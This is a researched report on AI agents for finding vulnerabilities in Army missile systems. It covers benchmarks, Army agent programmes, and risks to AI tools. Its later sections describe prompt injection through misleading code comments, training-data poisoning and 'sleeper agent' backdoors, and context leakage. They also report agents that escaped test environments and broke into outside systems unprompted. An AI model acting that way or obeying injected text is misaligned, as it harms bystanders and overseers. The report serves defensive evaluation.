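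The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested models on compiled code, which may be all the Army has for some older equipment. In Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), 18 models looked for flaws in two programs without seeing the source code. One was a small program with a planted flaw, and the other was a large software library in real use, with a subtle flaw that nobody had seen before.

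American and Chinese models performed well on the planted flaw, but nearly all of them missed the real one. One leading model examined the right component but judged it safe. According to Booz Allen, only Anthropic's most advanced models identified the real flaw, and only Claude Mythos understood it well enough to exploit it. These results are a reason not to trust an agent that reports no problems, and not to test Seekr's agents only on planted flaws.

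The details of the test are less reliable than the general pattern. Booz Allen wrote that models of all kinds scored near the maximum on the planted flaw, yet its ranking gives eight of the 18 models a zero for finding vulnerabilities. It also wrote that all nine frontier models it accessed over the internet scored zero on the real flaw, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's success. One real flaw is also a very small sample, and Booz Allen sells cyber services to the government while urging it to invest in them.

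BB Arena, a benchmark of websites and the interfaces between programs, also withholds the source code. In BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026), the best model solved 22 of 100 exercises in late November. To get credit, a model had to prove all four stages of an attack, so many partial successes counted as failures. None of the top five was among the strongest models available by then. Even so, the score suggests that missing source code is still a serious obstacle for many models.

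The firmware test by He and colleagues, in which agents nearly always failed, involved systems more like a launcher's computers than any of these other tests did. Cooling Tower's industrial controller is the closest in purpose to those computers because it also sends commands to machinery, but Cooling Tower was a simulation.

The table compares the main tests with a missile battery. A dash means that the feature was not a clear part of the test.

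| Test | Source code | Hardware | Timing | Documentation | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge | Yes | Cloud servers | Not scored | Public projects | None |
| *CyberGym* | Yes | Ordinary computers | Not scored | Description of each flaw | None |
| FrontierCyber | For some targets | Commercial products | Not scored | Whatever is public | Product's own protections, at least one switched off |
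| Booz Allen, code test | No | Ordinary computers | Not scored | – | None |
| Zero Energy | – | Simulated company network | Not scored | – | Strong controls, nobody watching |
| Cooling Tower | – | Simulated industrial controls | Not scored | – | Nobody watching |
| He and colleagues, firmware | Usually not | Internet-connected devices | Not scored | Number of a known flaw | None |
| Missile battery | Perhaps not for old parts | Purpose-built, some of it decades old | Milliseconds can matter | Extensive, but old and partly secret | Trained crew, few outside connections |

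The largest gaps are in hardware and timing. An agent may correctly find a flaw in a program but misjudge whether anyone could exploit it while the radar, launcher and missile are exchanging messages. Agents that did well in every other row of the table could still fail on hardware and timing, and only a test on the Army's equipment would show it.

Documentation is the only area where the Army may have an advantage. Its agents could use interface specifications, past test reports and the knowledge of engineers who work on the weapon. The models had much less help in most of the tests, so the results may understate what an agent could do inside the missile centre.

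### General models and fine-tuned ones

Seekr proposes to build and fine-tune models for this work, but the tests offer more support for using the strongest general model available and giving it good tools.

In the AI Cyber Challenge, the teams spent about 94% of their language-model budgets on general models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Two teams fine-tuned a model, but only Team Atlanta used one in the final. Its fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama only chose which pieces of code to show to the models that wrote patches. Zhang and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning was costly and uncertain, and that training data were hard to get.

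The winner's choice therefore supports fine-tuning for small supporting tasks, but not for the system's main ability. The competition also influenced that choice, because AI companies had donated credits for their own models, which left teams little reason to train a cheaper one.

Booz Allen's ranking includes GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of an OpenAI model tuned for security work. It scored 23 for finding vulnerabilities, compared with 39 for the general model GPT-5.6 Sol and 74 for Claude Mythos. This is weak evidence against fine-tuning, because GPT-5.6 Sol is newer and would probably have outscored an untuned GPT-5.5 too. A fair test would compare the same model before and after tuning. When Radaideh and Khreis did this with much smaller search models, tuning helped one and harmed others.

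The tuned model's one practical advantage was that it carried out a task requiring stealth, which OpenAI's general model refused. Refusals have since become more common. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set designed to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that writes exploits for the Army needs either special access to such a model or a model of its own.

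Secrecy is the other strong argument for Seekr's plan. In practice, a disconnected computer can usually run only open-weight models, which anyone can download. AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the closed models released four to seven months earlier.

If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, that delay means open models can handle tasks between about a third and just over half as long as the leading models can. This is a rough estimate, and the true gap could be larger. AISI cautioned that its comparison does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The two open models it named, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are both Chinese, which may rule them out for the Army. The best American open model in Booz Allen's ranking, Nvidia's Nemotron-Ultra, scored 29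 for finding vulnerabilities, slightly above GLM-5.2 and well below the leaders.

Good engineering can make up for part of a weaker model's disadvantage. Trail of Bits avoided the most expensive models, broke each problem into small, well-defined steps, and used language models only where conventional tools fell short. It came second at a cost of $39,600. Booz Allen found that Claude Sonnet, a mid-range model, came close to Claude Mythos in attacking a network when given software to manage its tools and memory. These results are encouraging for Seekr, whose main product is a platform for building such workflows.

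Fine-tuning might still help with the Army's own jargon and message formats. The missile centre could test this with little effort, using flaws it has already confirmed and repaired. It could keep some of them out of the training data and restore the unrepaired software on a testbed. It could then give the same tools and budget to a fine-tuned model, the model it came from and the best general model that security rules allow. The comparison should count the real flaws each model misses and the hours engineers spend on its false alarms.

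## Experience with AI agents in commercial software and Army networks

AI agents have found real flaws in software that millions of people use, and the Army has let some of its own agents work on a live network. Most public information about the results comes from the organisations that built or run the agents. The experience is still useful to the missile centre, mainly because it shows how much work remains after an agent reports a flaw.

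### Flaws in widely used software

Google's Big Sleep is one of the older programmes. In November 2024 Google announced that the agent had found a memory error in a development version of SQLite, a database built into most phones and web browsers. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. In August 2025 Google announced 20 flaws, mostly in open-source software such as the video library FFmpeg. The agent found and reproduced each one by itself, but a human expert checked every report before Google sent it.

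OpenAI introduced a similar agent, Aardvark, in October 2025. It reads a project's code, tries to trigger suspected flaws in an isolated environment and proposes patches. At launch, OpenAI said ten of the flaws Aardvark had found in open-source projects had received CVE numbers.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, is much larger. It gives selected companies and open-source developers access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Anthropic said at the launch that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws. Professional reviewers had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic hired the reviewers, and the 89% is not the share of reports confirmed as real, but it suggests that most of those reports described real problems.

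Developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws at that point. Most of the reports were new, so this figure is a poor guide to how many flaws developers will eventually fix. But it shows how quickly a model can create a backlog of repairs, and repairs to a missile system would take even longer.

False reports add to the queue. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, wrote that fewer than 5% of the security reports his project received in 2025 were real, compared with more than 15% in earlier years. At those rates, the developers had to read more than 20 reports for each real flaw in 2025, up from fewer than seven. Stenberg blamed much of the change on careless reports written with AI, and curl stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026.

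AI also helped curl in the same year. A security researcher, Joshua Rogers, ran several AI-based analysers on its code and sent the developers a long list of suspected problems, which led to about 50 fixes, mostly for ordinary bugs. Rogers understood the output and had a reason to care about its quality, which apparently wasn't true of many of the reward-seekers. The centre's engineers would have to check the findings of Seekr's agents in the same way, or the programme offices could be left sorting through poor reports, as curl's developers were.

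These programmes are good evidence that agents can find unknown flaws in real products, since nobody planted the flaws, but weak evidence that agents are better than the alternatives. Google, for example, did not have a second team search the same code on the same budget without an agent. Companies also tend to announce the flaws they find and say little about the code they searched without success. A comparison matters because cheaper tools can do well too. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a conventional fuzzer found more than half of the planted flaws.

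### The Cathedral case

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Cathedral said the agents had reached salary records and internal messages.

Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the agents had not reached its model weights, source code or customers' conversations with its models. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

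Both companies have an interest in how the incident is told, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic has a reputation to protect. But they agree that the agents got in, and the target was a working company with its own defenders, whereas the networks in the UK institute's tests were unmonitored. It is hard to judge from one success how often such attacks work, because a startup has no reason to publicise the companies its agents failed to enter.

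The route is relevant to weapons because they can rely on contractors' networks. In at least one of the Pentagon tests that GAO reviewed for its 2018 audit, the test team could not attack a contractor's network that the weapon relied on. If Seekr's agents examine only the Army's own equipment, they could miss entry points in such networks.

### The April 2026 exercise

The Army's recent agent projects grew partly out of a half-day meeting at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), 14 senior executives attended from companies including Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They worked through an imagined Indo-Pacific crisis in which an adversary used AI to attack Army networks continuously, adapting the attacks faster than human defenders could respond.

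The Army asked the executives for existing tools it could use on a large scale. It also wanted ideas for dealing with old systems and uneven modernisation, which make its networks harder to defend. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that the group discussed how to lure and manipulate an enemy's agents, and which jobs the Army could eventually automate completely. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, told reporters that developments he had expected in 12 to 18 months had already arrived.

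Nobody tested a product at the exercise, so it is evidence of what the Army wants, not of what works. Many of the executives also came from companies that could profit from its conclusions. Eubank left with 19 points to consider, none of them a specific product.

The follow-up programme is called Army Rapid Development of Cyber Defense Systems (ARDS). Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Army had identified 17 to 20 possible efforts and chosen three to start with. The first was Project Griffin, which is meant to detect and stop attacks on Army networks. The second would use agents to deceive intruders.

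### Project Griffin

Griffin is a pilot project for a group of agents that read data from the Army's network sensors and act on what they find. The Army published its request in August 2026. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) reported that the agents would send commands to security tools the Army can already use, such as Microsoft Defender, rather than change the network directly. Their jobs would include changing firewall settings and patching vulnerabilities, according to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026).

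The Army wanted administrators to be able to set how confident the system must be before it takes a particular kind of action. It also asked for a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions within seconds, an "undo" function that reverses commands, and a record of everything the system does. These requirements are sensible for a live network, where a false alarm could cut off a legitimate user, though the undo function would help less if that user needed the connection during an attack.

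Companies had about a week to respond, and more than 100 did. The Army chose AWS and World Wide Technology, a technology services company. Harper (2026) reported on 28 October, in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*, that the pilot is worth $2.6 million in total. An even split would give each company $1.3 million, roughly five times the $249,000 that Seekr's contract may be worth. World Wide Technology is working with the company Crogl to connect agents to the tools and data that cyber teams use, partly through MCP, a standard that SeekrFlow also supports.

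The Army has bought a pilot program, and there is no public report that Griffin's agents are defending a network yet. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, has said that the agents would respond with a human operator, and perhaps without one in the future.

Even a fast Army project can take months. After the April exercise, the Army said it intended to pilot promising tools within 30 to 90 days, though it may have meant that each pilot would last that long, as Axios described the plan. It published the Griffin request after 115 days and announced the winners after about six months. Griffin moved faster than Seekr's project if Seekr's contract came from topic A254-006, whose deadline for proposals was a year before the contract was announced.

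Wayne Sok, who manages defensive cyber products for the Army, warned bidders about the cost of tokens, the units of text that AI companies usually charge for. He did not want a pilot that looked good and then became too expensive. This is a bigger problem for Griffin than for Seekr, because Griffin's agents have to read sensor data as long as the network is running. An analysis of a launcher's software eventually ends, although the Army would need to repeat parts of it after each update.

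### Task Force Lexington

Army Cyber Command also builds its own agents. In April 2026, it set up Task Force Lexington, a team of about ten people, to develop and train them. AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* describes a job that ranges from simple staff work to hunting for intruders on the Pentagon's network.

The task force trains each agent for a job that a soldier or civilian would otherwise do, such as data engineer or host analyst (someone who looks for signs of an attack on individual computers). According to TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions as humans keep control*, an agent must pass a job qualification before it receives a mission. If it makes a mistake, people correct its approach and train it further.

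The task force already uses these agents under supervision on the Army's part of the Pentagon network, after they practise in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. By October it had also planned a complete team of agents modelled on a Cyber Protection Team, one of the units that defend military networks. In DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), Eubank said the task force had built and trained agents for these roles, but it is unclear how many work on the live network.

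The agents on Army networks draw on existing data. The U.S. Army's *Speed as a weapon* describes Gabriel Nimbus, the Army's large data platform, as its main system for defensive cyber operations. Seekr's agents would have far less data to learn from. A network produces new records every second, while a missile battery's interface specification might change only every few years, and confirmed attacks on Patriot's software are presumably rare.

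Eubank said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, according to Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*. Six months is about 125 working days, so the agent would be roughly 60 times as fast. Eubank did not say what the task was, how accurate the agent was, or how long people spent checking its work. If checking took ten days, the job would take 12 days in total, and the agent would make it only about ten times as fast. That would still be impressive, but one example chosen by the commander cannot show what agents typically achieve.

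Eubank said in October that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop", and that the agents checked in with their human team every day. At the speed he described, an agent would do about three months of an officer's work between checks. That may be safe if the agent is only sorting records, but it would be very loose control over an agent that can change settings or delete files.

A governance board inside the command decides which tasks agents may do without human involvement. Eubank plans to loosen the restrictions gradually as the agents improve. In August he said that no agent had permission to accept risk on its own, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. In October he said that none had "strayed". This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of what the agents would do with more freedom, because they had worked for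 only a few months and under tight limits.

### Agents for offensive use

Army Cyber Command is also planning to use AI agents for attack. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), published on 19 October, describes documents The Intercept obtained about a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. Its agents would move through an adversary's computer systems and "neutralize" targets, which could mean disabling them temporarily or permanently. The programme is "primarily focused" on offensive missions, according to a document written to answer companies' questions.

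The software would behave somewhat like a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself between machines. In an example from the Army's slides, it lands on a laptop, identifies the other devices on the network and makes a version of itself for each type. It would report back as little as possible and effectively destroy itself when finished, according to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's article.

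Army Cyber Command did not respond to The Intercept's questions, including one about how it would prevent accidental damage. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, found the June slides on the public website of the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, which runs the effort with Army Cyber Command's technology centre. The site also says the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", but the statement that attack is the main purpose comes from the leaked document.

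ECHOTRIBBLE is at an early stage. Companies submitted 65 proposals, five companies presented their ideas in October, and the Army picked one on 8 October without naming it. The Army had not yet awarded a contract. The slides listed a prototype for about 23 November, roughly six months after work was to start. If the work still takes six months, a prototype is unlikely before April 2027.

The experts The Intercept interviewed worried about where such an agent might go. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, asked whether it might pass through an American water utility that the adversary was using as a base, and shut the utility down too. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who founded a group that wants a moratorium on AI development, called the plan "incredibly dangerous". Recent cases support the concern. According to The Intercept, agents that nobody had told to attack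 anything broke into Australian government computers and the AI company Hugging Face, and uploaded malicious software to RubyGems, a site where programmers share code.

US Cyber Command, the joint command for military cyber operations, has taken a more cautious public position. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said that it would "never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool", according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*. The two positions are compatible if a person approves each mission and the agent then works alone. But an agent that hardly reports back would be difficult to supervise or stop once it started.

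Novotny also wants systems that can switch between models, including open ones made in China. His attitude is more permissive than SeekrFlow's warnings about foreign models would suggest, though he was not speaking for the missile centre.

### How Seekr's task differs

The table shows how far each Army effort had got by early December 2026, according to public information.

| Effort | Agents' task | Bought | In use | Planned |
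|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Griffin | Detect and stop attacks on Army networks | Pilot worth $2.6 million | No public report | Possibly responses without a human operator |
| Task Force Lexington | Hunt for intruders and do other cyber jobs | Agents developed in-house | Yes, under supervision | A full team of agents, with looser limits over time |
| ECHOTRIBBLE | Disable targets in adversaries' systems | One bid chosen, contract to follow | No public report | Prototype |
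| Seekr | Find vulnerabilities in weapons | Contract announced in January | No public report | Fine-tuned models and new exploits |

Griffin and Lexington watch live networks, and ECHOTRIBBLE is meant to attack them. Seekr's agents are supposed to study weapons for engineers and testers, who then decide what to do. In the invented missile battery, a Griffin agent might notice a forged readiness report and block the computer that sent it, and a Lexington agent might search for the intruder who took it over. Seekr's agents would try to find the missing check months earlier, so that engineers could add it before an attack.

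Mistakes therefore have different consequences. If Seekr's agent raises a false alarm, an engineer may lose a day in the laboratory. The same kind of mistake by a Griffin agent could disconnect a working computer, and an ECHOTRIBBLE agent could damage a bystander's network. A flaw that Seekr's agent misses does no immediate harm, but it may stay in the weapon for years because people believe the software has been checked.

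Seekr's project is closer to ECHOTRIBBLE in that both involve software that can write attacks. The cases in which agents attacked outside organisations are relevant even though Seekr's agents would have no orders to attack a live target. DefenseScoop reported that several AI companies had disclosed agents breaking out of their test environments. An agent that writes exploits for a launcher should therefore work on equipment with no connection to the internet or to a battery in service, because a written instruction to stay inside the laboratory would not be enough.

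The missile centre could borrow Lexington's practice of making each agent qualify for a narrow job before giving it real work. It should be more careful with Eubank's figures on speed, because searching network records differs from finding a timing fault in a radar. Google's and Anthropic's programmes are closer to the centre's work, since their agents also look for flaws in code before an attacker can use them.

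The Army's own Project Gatekeeper is a closer match. It uses AI to vet companies' software in an isolated environment before the software joins the Army's network. Lawrence (2026), in *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper*, reported the plan on 14 October, and DefenseScoop described the project as going live less than two weeks later. The Army has more influence at that stage than it does with Patriot, because it can refuse the software until the company fixes a flaw. It has depended on much of Patriot's software for years and cannot simply send it back.

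## Research on attacks against AI tools, and what it means for this one

Seekr's agents would read a weapon's design documents, list its flaws and write code to exploit them. An adversary who stole the documents, list or code would save a great deal of work, and one who misled the agents could keep a flaw hidden. The Army has the same worry about the agents it wants for Project Griffin. Army official Wayne Sok told an industry audience in August 2026 that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed", DefenseScoop reported.

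### Theft of the model or its findings

A thief could take the design documents, the list of flaws, the exploits, or the model that Seekr fine-tuned on them. The model is the least obvious target, but language models memorise parts of their training data, so someone who can only query a model may still recover some of the documents it was trained on.

In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), researchers recovered up to 94.9% of the queries used to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model. This figure is an upper limit because it assumes that the attacker knows every opening word in the training queries and how many queries begin with each. The attack also works only if the publisher of the original model prepared the model for it in advance.

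SeekrFlow's fine-tuning data consist of question-and-answer pairs, and the questions can be useful to an adversary even without the answers. An adversary who saw a question about what a launcher does when two fault reports arrive within a second would know where to look for a weakness.

The usual safeguard is to run the model on a disconnected machine, where outsiders cannot query it. This works well unless the adversary has an accomplice inside the laboratory, but it protects only that machine. Seekr's business network might be an easier target, since Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software.

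Even if the system is isolated, the Army must still control what each person inside the laboratory can see. It can restrict a document to the people who need it, but a fine-tuned model mixes everything it learned and cannot reliably withhold material that a user isn't cleared to see. Engineers could instead keep the documents in a searchable store and give the model only those the user may read. This is a second reason, besides the mixed results of fine-tuning, to try a general model with good documents before fine-tuning one.

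A model can also leak information it has been given. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze and colleagues (2026) placed secret numbers in the material given to eight proprietary models, then tried to infer them from the models' replies to ordinary requests. They recovered all four digits of a secret 82% of the time, whereas a random guess would succeed once in 10,000 tries. They also trained an attacking model that extracted complete Social Security numbers from a realistic agent.

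More capable models leaked more, so Fairoze and colleagues suspect that leakage comes with capability and that developers cannot simply patch it. This is a problem for the Army because the most capable models are also the best at finding flaws. Many sensitive facts about a weapon, such as a radio frequency or a time limit, are short numbers like the ones in the experiment.

An attacker has to see the model's output to exploit this. The Army could therefore keep everything an agent writes as secret as the most secret document it has read. That rule should work, but it would prevent an agent with access to classified files from writing an unclassified summary for a supplier.

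An agent's web searches can also reveal a secret, even though each one may look harmless. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) examines agents that combine a company's private documents with web searches. An observer who collects enough of these searches can infer private information. In the example of the invented missile battery, an agent might look up a processor, then a radio chip, then a flaw in a program that handles messages. None of these searches mentions a missile, but together they describe the control station and its suspected weakness.

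MosaicLeaks describes training agents to avoid the searches that revealed the most. The missile centre could more simply turn off SeekrFlow's web search and keep a local copy of the public vulnerability databases. The agents would then miss any flaw reported since the last update, which seems an acceptable trade-off.

The agents' own reports raise the same problem, since a ranked list of flaws combines facts from dozens of documents. The centre could write a separate report for each part of the weapon and limit who reads more than one. But mission vulnerabilities arise from how the parts work together, so someone has to read all the reports.

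### Poisoned data and hidden instructions

An adversary may gain more by misleading the agents than by stealing information from them. One way to mislead them is to tamper with the model's training data. Another is to plant text in a document or program that the agent will later analyse, which security researchers call *prompt injection*. This can work because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it analyses as text, and can mistake one for the other.

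*ALIBI* (2026) tested four AI-based vulnerability detectors, including systems built from several frontier agents, and found that misleading comments in a program's source code could make them overlook planted flaws. Comments are notes for human readers and have no effect on what the program does.

Patriot's oldest code is probably safe from this trick, because its programmers wrote it long before AI vulnerability detectors existed. New code from suppliers and open-source projects is more exposed. Threat intelligence may be the riskiest material, because it can include malicious software and messages that the adversary wrote.

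Engineers can remove the comments before the agent reads the code, or run the analysis with and without them and look into any differences. Removing comments can also discard useful information, since they often explain what old code is for. Conventional analysers ignore comments, so the centre could forbid an agent to dismiss an analyser's warning just because a comment says the code is safe. These measures would not stop every attack, because attackers could also put misleading text in compiled programs and manuals.

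Tampering with training data is harder to detect. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, warned in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that adversaries could poison the web data that commercial models learn from. She also warned that a model could contain a "sleeper agent", a hidden behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances.

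The standard precaution is to record where each training example came from and who changed it. The missile centre can do this for its own manuals and test reports, but not for the base model, which another company trained on a large part of the web. Testing the model may not reveal a hidden behaviour, because no test can try every circumstance that might trigger it. A second check with unrelated software gives better protection, because an adversary would have to fool both.

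### Missed flaws and false confidence

Agents also miss flaws when no adversary is interfering, as nearly all the models did with the real flaw in Booz Allen's test. If engineers treat a report of no problems as clearance, they may skip a check that would have found a flaw the agent missed.

A clean result is more reassuring if the agent detects a larger share of flaws. Suppose that 10% of a weapon's programs contain a serious flaw, and that the agent wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

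| Flawed programs that the agent detects | Chance that a program it passes is flawed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the agent's approval is worthless, because the program is as likely to be flawed as it was before the analysis. An attack like the one in ALIBI could move an agent from the top row towards the bottom one for the programs that an adversary cares about, without the engineers seeing anything unusual.

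The danger grows if the agent replaces a human reviewer. Suppose 10 programs are flawed and a reviewer working alone finds half of them, missing five. An agent that detects 60% would miss four. If both check every program and their mistakes are unrelated, they would miss only two on average. A short-staffed centre will be tempted to drop the reviewer, which would reduce the number of missed flaws by one, while using both would reduce it by three.

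The centre could plant known flaws in the programs the agent examines and count how many it reports. This takes little effort, but it overstates the agent's ability if planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones, as they were for Booz Allen. Analysts could get a fairer measure by re-examining a sample of the programs that the agent passed. With the middle row's figures, a reviewer who finds half the flaws would have to read about 43 of those programs to find one flaw that the agent missed. The centre could reduce this work by re-examining only programs on which a critical mission function depends.

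### Reuse of the exploits

An exploit that works on a launcher in an Alabama laboratory may also work on launchers of the same type abroad. Germany, Japan and several other countries operate Patriot, and their batteries would stay at risk until they installed the fix too. If the flaw is in a commercial component, the exploit might also work against a hospital or power company that uses that component.

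EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows that the US National Security Agency developed, is the best-known precedent. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry malware used it to spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it. An exploit for a missile launcher could not spread like that because so few people can reach a launcher, but weapons take much longer to patch than Windows does.

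The agents themselves could also cause harm, as those that escaped their test environments did. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Liability would give companies a strong reason to contain their agents, but it would do less to stop someone who steals an exploit and uses it.

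Testers can limit the damage by working on isolated equipment, making each exploit no more powerful than the test requires, and deleting it once engineers have repaired the flaw. Isolation is a good defence against accidents but is less reliable against theft. Even the National Security Agency, one of the most secretive organisations in the United States, lost its EternalBlue exploit.

Repairing the flaw is the only safeguard that still works after a leak. The Army should therefore be wary of generating exploits much faster than the programme offices can fix the flaws they use. Warning allies and manufacturers would also help, although more people would then know about a weakness in an American weapon.

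### How the military tests its own AI

In March 2025, DARPA asked companies to help with Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a programme to build a red team that attacks military AI. DARPA officials warned that nobody had a way to assess whether AI systems already in military use were vulnerable to such attacks, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025). SABER focuses on self-steering ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years.

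The red team was to attack these vehicles in field exercises lasting at least seven days. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the exercises would include poisoned data and give the attackers varying amounts of inside information, to see how much difference that information makes.

SABER would not have tested Seekr's agents, because DARPA excluded language models. DARPA also wanted the red team to find and report weaknesses, and left defences to others. Still, DARPA planned to produce a reusable set of tools, and its work on poisoned data might help someone who later tests a system like Seekr's.

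The Army's own red-teaming platform, the Army Responsible-AI Guardrail Utility System (ARGUS), is a closer match. *CECOM ASIC hosts Summer 2026 System Security Engineering Forum* (Hochenberg, 2026) described it as an automated adversary that runs more than 1,000 tests on a language model before deployment. The tests cover prompt injection, bias and harmful content. Its "enforce mode" can also block malicious prompts and outputs while the model is in use.

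The Army has not published how many attacks get past ARGUS, and its account does not mention the missile centre or Seekr. A standard set of tests helps catch known weaknesses, but a determined attacker will change tactics after each failure. A filter that blocks harmful output might also block the exploits that Seekr's agents are supposed to write, so the centre would probably have to adjust the filter.

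In January 2026, the Army also sought a contractor to develop GUARD, software that would produce "risk profiles" of AI systems. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that GUARD would map a system's inputs, actions and events so that analysts could look for unexpected behaviour before, during and after field tests. Similar software could show how Seekr's agents behave when a document contains a hidden instruction, but the Army has not announced a plan to use it that way.

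### Seekr's claims about traceable outputs

Seekr's main answer to worries about trust is that people can check its agents' work. In *Where the Mission Lives* (Whittington, 2026), a newly hired Seekr executive wrote that customers can trace a decision through the reasoning, retrieved data and parts of the model that produced it. In *Seekr's Derek Britton on AI Outputs & High-Stakes Work* (Edwards, 2026), his colleague Derek Britton said every output should point to a record, rule or verified source, and people must have real authority to overrule it.

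Seekr's *Explainability* describes the platform's different methods for tracing what influenced an agent's answer. To test a document that the agent retrieved, Seekr removes it, generates the answer again and measures how much the answer changes. This is better than asking a model to cite its own sources, because the model could cite a document that had no effect on the answer. But if two manuals contain the same fact in different words, removing either one may change little, so the method could underrate both.

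Seekr's method for fine-tuned models is less convincing. It uses another language model to rate how strongly each question-and-answer pair in the training data influenced a response. The rating is an informed judgment of how closely the two texts resemble each other, because the rating model had no data on what the training changed.

SeekrFlow also logs every model call and tool use. If the agent reported a suspected flaw in a launcher, an engineer could see which analyser it ran and what the analyser returned. The log would help trace a strange finding to a tampered document. It would help much less with a flaw the agent never reported, because there would be no finding to trace, though it could still show which files the agent never opened.

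Every response also comes with a confidence score, which the missile centre could check against its laboratory results. If the scores are accurate, about 40 of every 50 findings scored at 80% should be real. Until someone makes that comparison, a high score might only add to false confidence.

Complete logs are also a better target for thieves, because a record of how an agent built an exploit is close to a set of instructions for rebuilding it. The centre would have to guard the logs as carefully as the exploits.

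An auditor can use traceability to see how an agent reached an answer, but needs tests to know how often its answers are right. Seekr seems to accept that customers need both, because its list of what they should require includes documented evidence, before a model goes into production, of where the model's data came from and how it performed. The announcement of the Army contract didn't mention any test that the agents have to pass, but the centre could require the same evidence from Seekr.

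### The dispute over testing research contracts

Khlaaf made her criticisms in the summer of 2025, after the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The office said the awards would speed up the military's adoption of AI (CDAO, 2025). Khlaaf noted that research projects and experimental uses might not require testing or a risk assessment, but argued that these contracts needed both because they concerned critical national security work.

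Khlaaf argued that "experimental use is not risk-free". If the military fine-tunes a model on critical data, she said, outsiders may be able to extract that data by observing the model's answers. Research on fine-tuned models supports her in principle, though the highest recovery rates depend on generous assumptions. She also thinks commercial models are much riskier than models built for military use. That comparison is harder to apply to Seekr, which would probably adapt a general model to a military purpose.

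The Pentagon replied that it would assess the risks while it developed prototypes and manage them "throughout the technology lifecycle". It declined to describe any tests. It argues more broadly that rival militaries are also adopting AI and that American forces need it to make decisions faster. The Army's Brandon Pugh similarly said that failing to use AI in cyber defence would put the Army at a disadvantage.

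The case for speed is stronger for weapon security than the Pentagon's general statements suggest. Hackers have reportedly already taken technical data on Patriot and THAAD, and could give it to their own AI agents. The longer the Army takes to approve its tools, the more time an adversary has to find a flaw first.

But some of the rules that slow the Pentagon down exist to catch exaggerated claims. In *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, Gledhill criticised the 2025 defence policy bill for rolling back tests of whether contractors' promises are technically feasible. Prototype agreements, a common way to buy new technology, are already exempt from some ordinary contract regulations, according to Calibre Defence. Seekr's contract type is not public, so it is unclear which rules apply.

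Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, took a position between the two sides. He was happy for people to experiment with the models, but wanted both the companies and the government to test them before anyone relied on them in operations.

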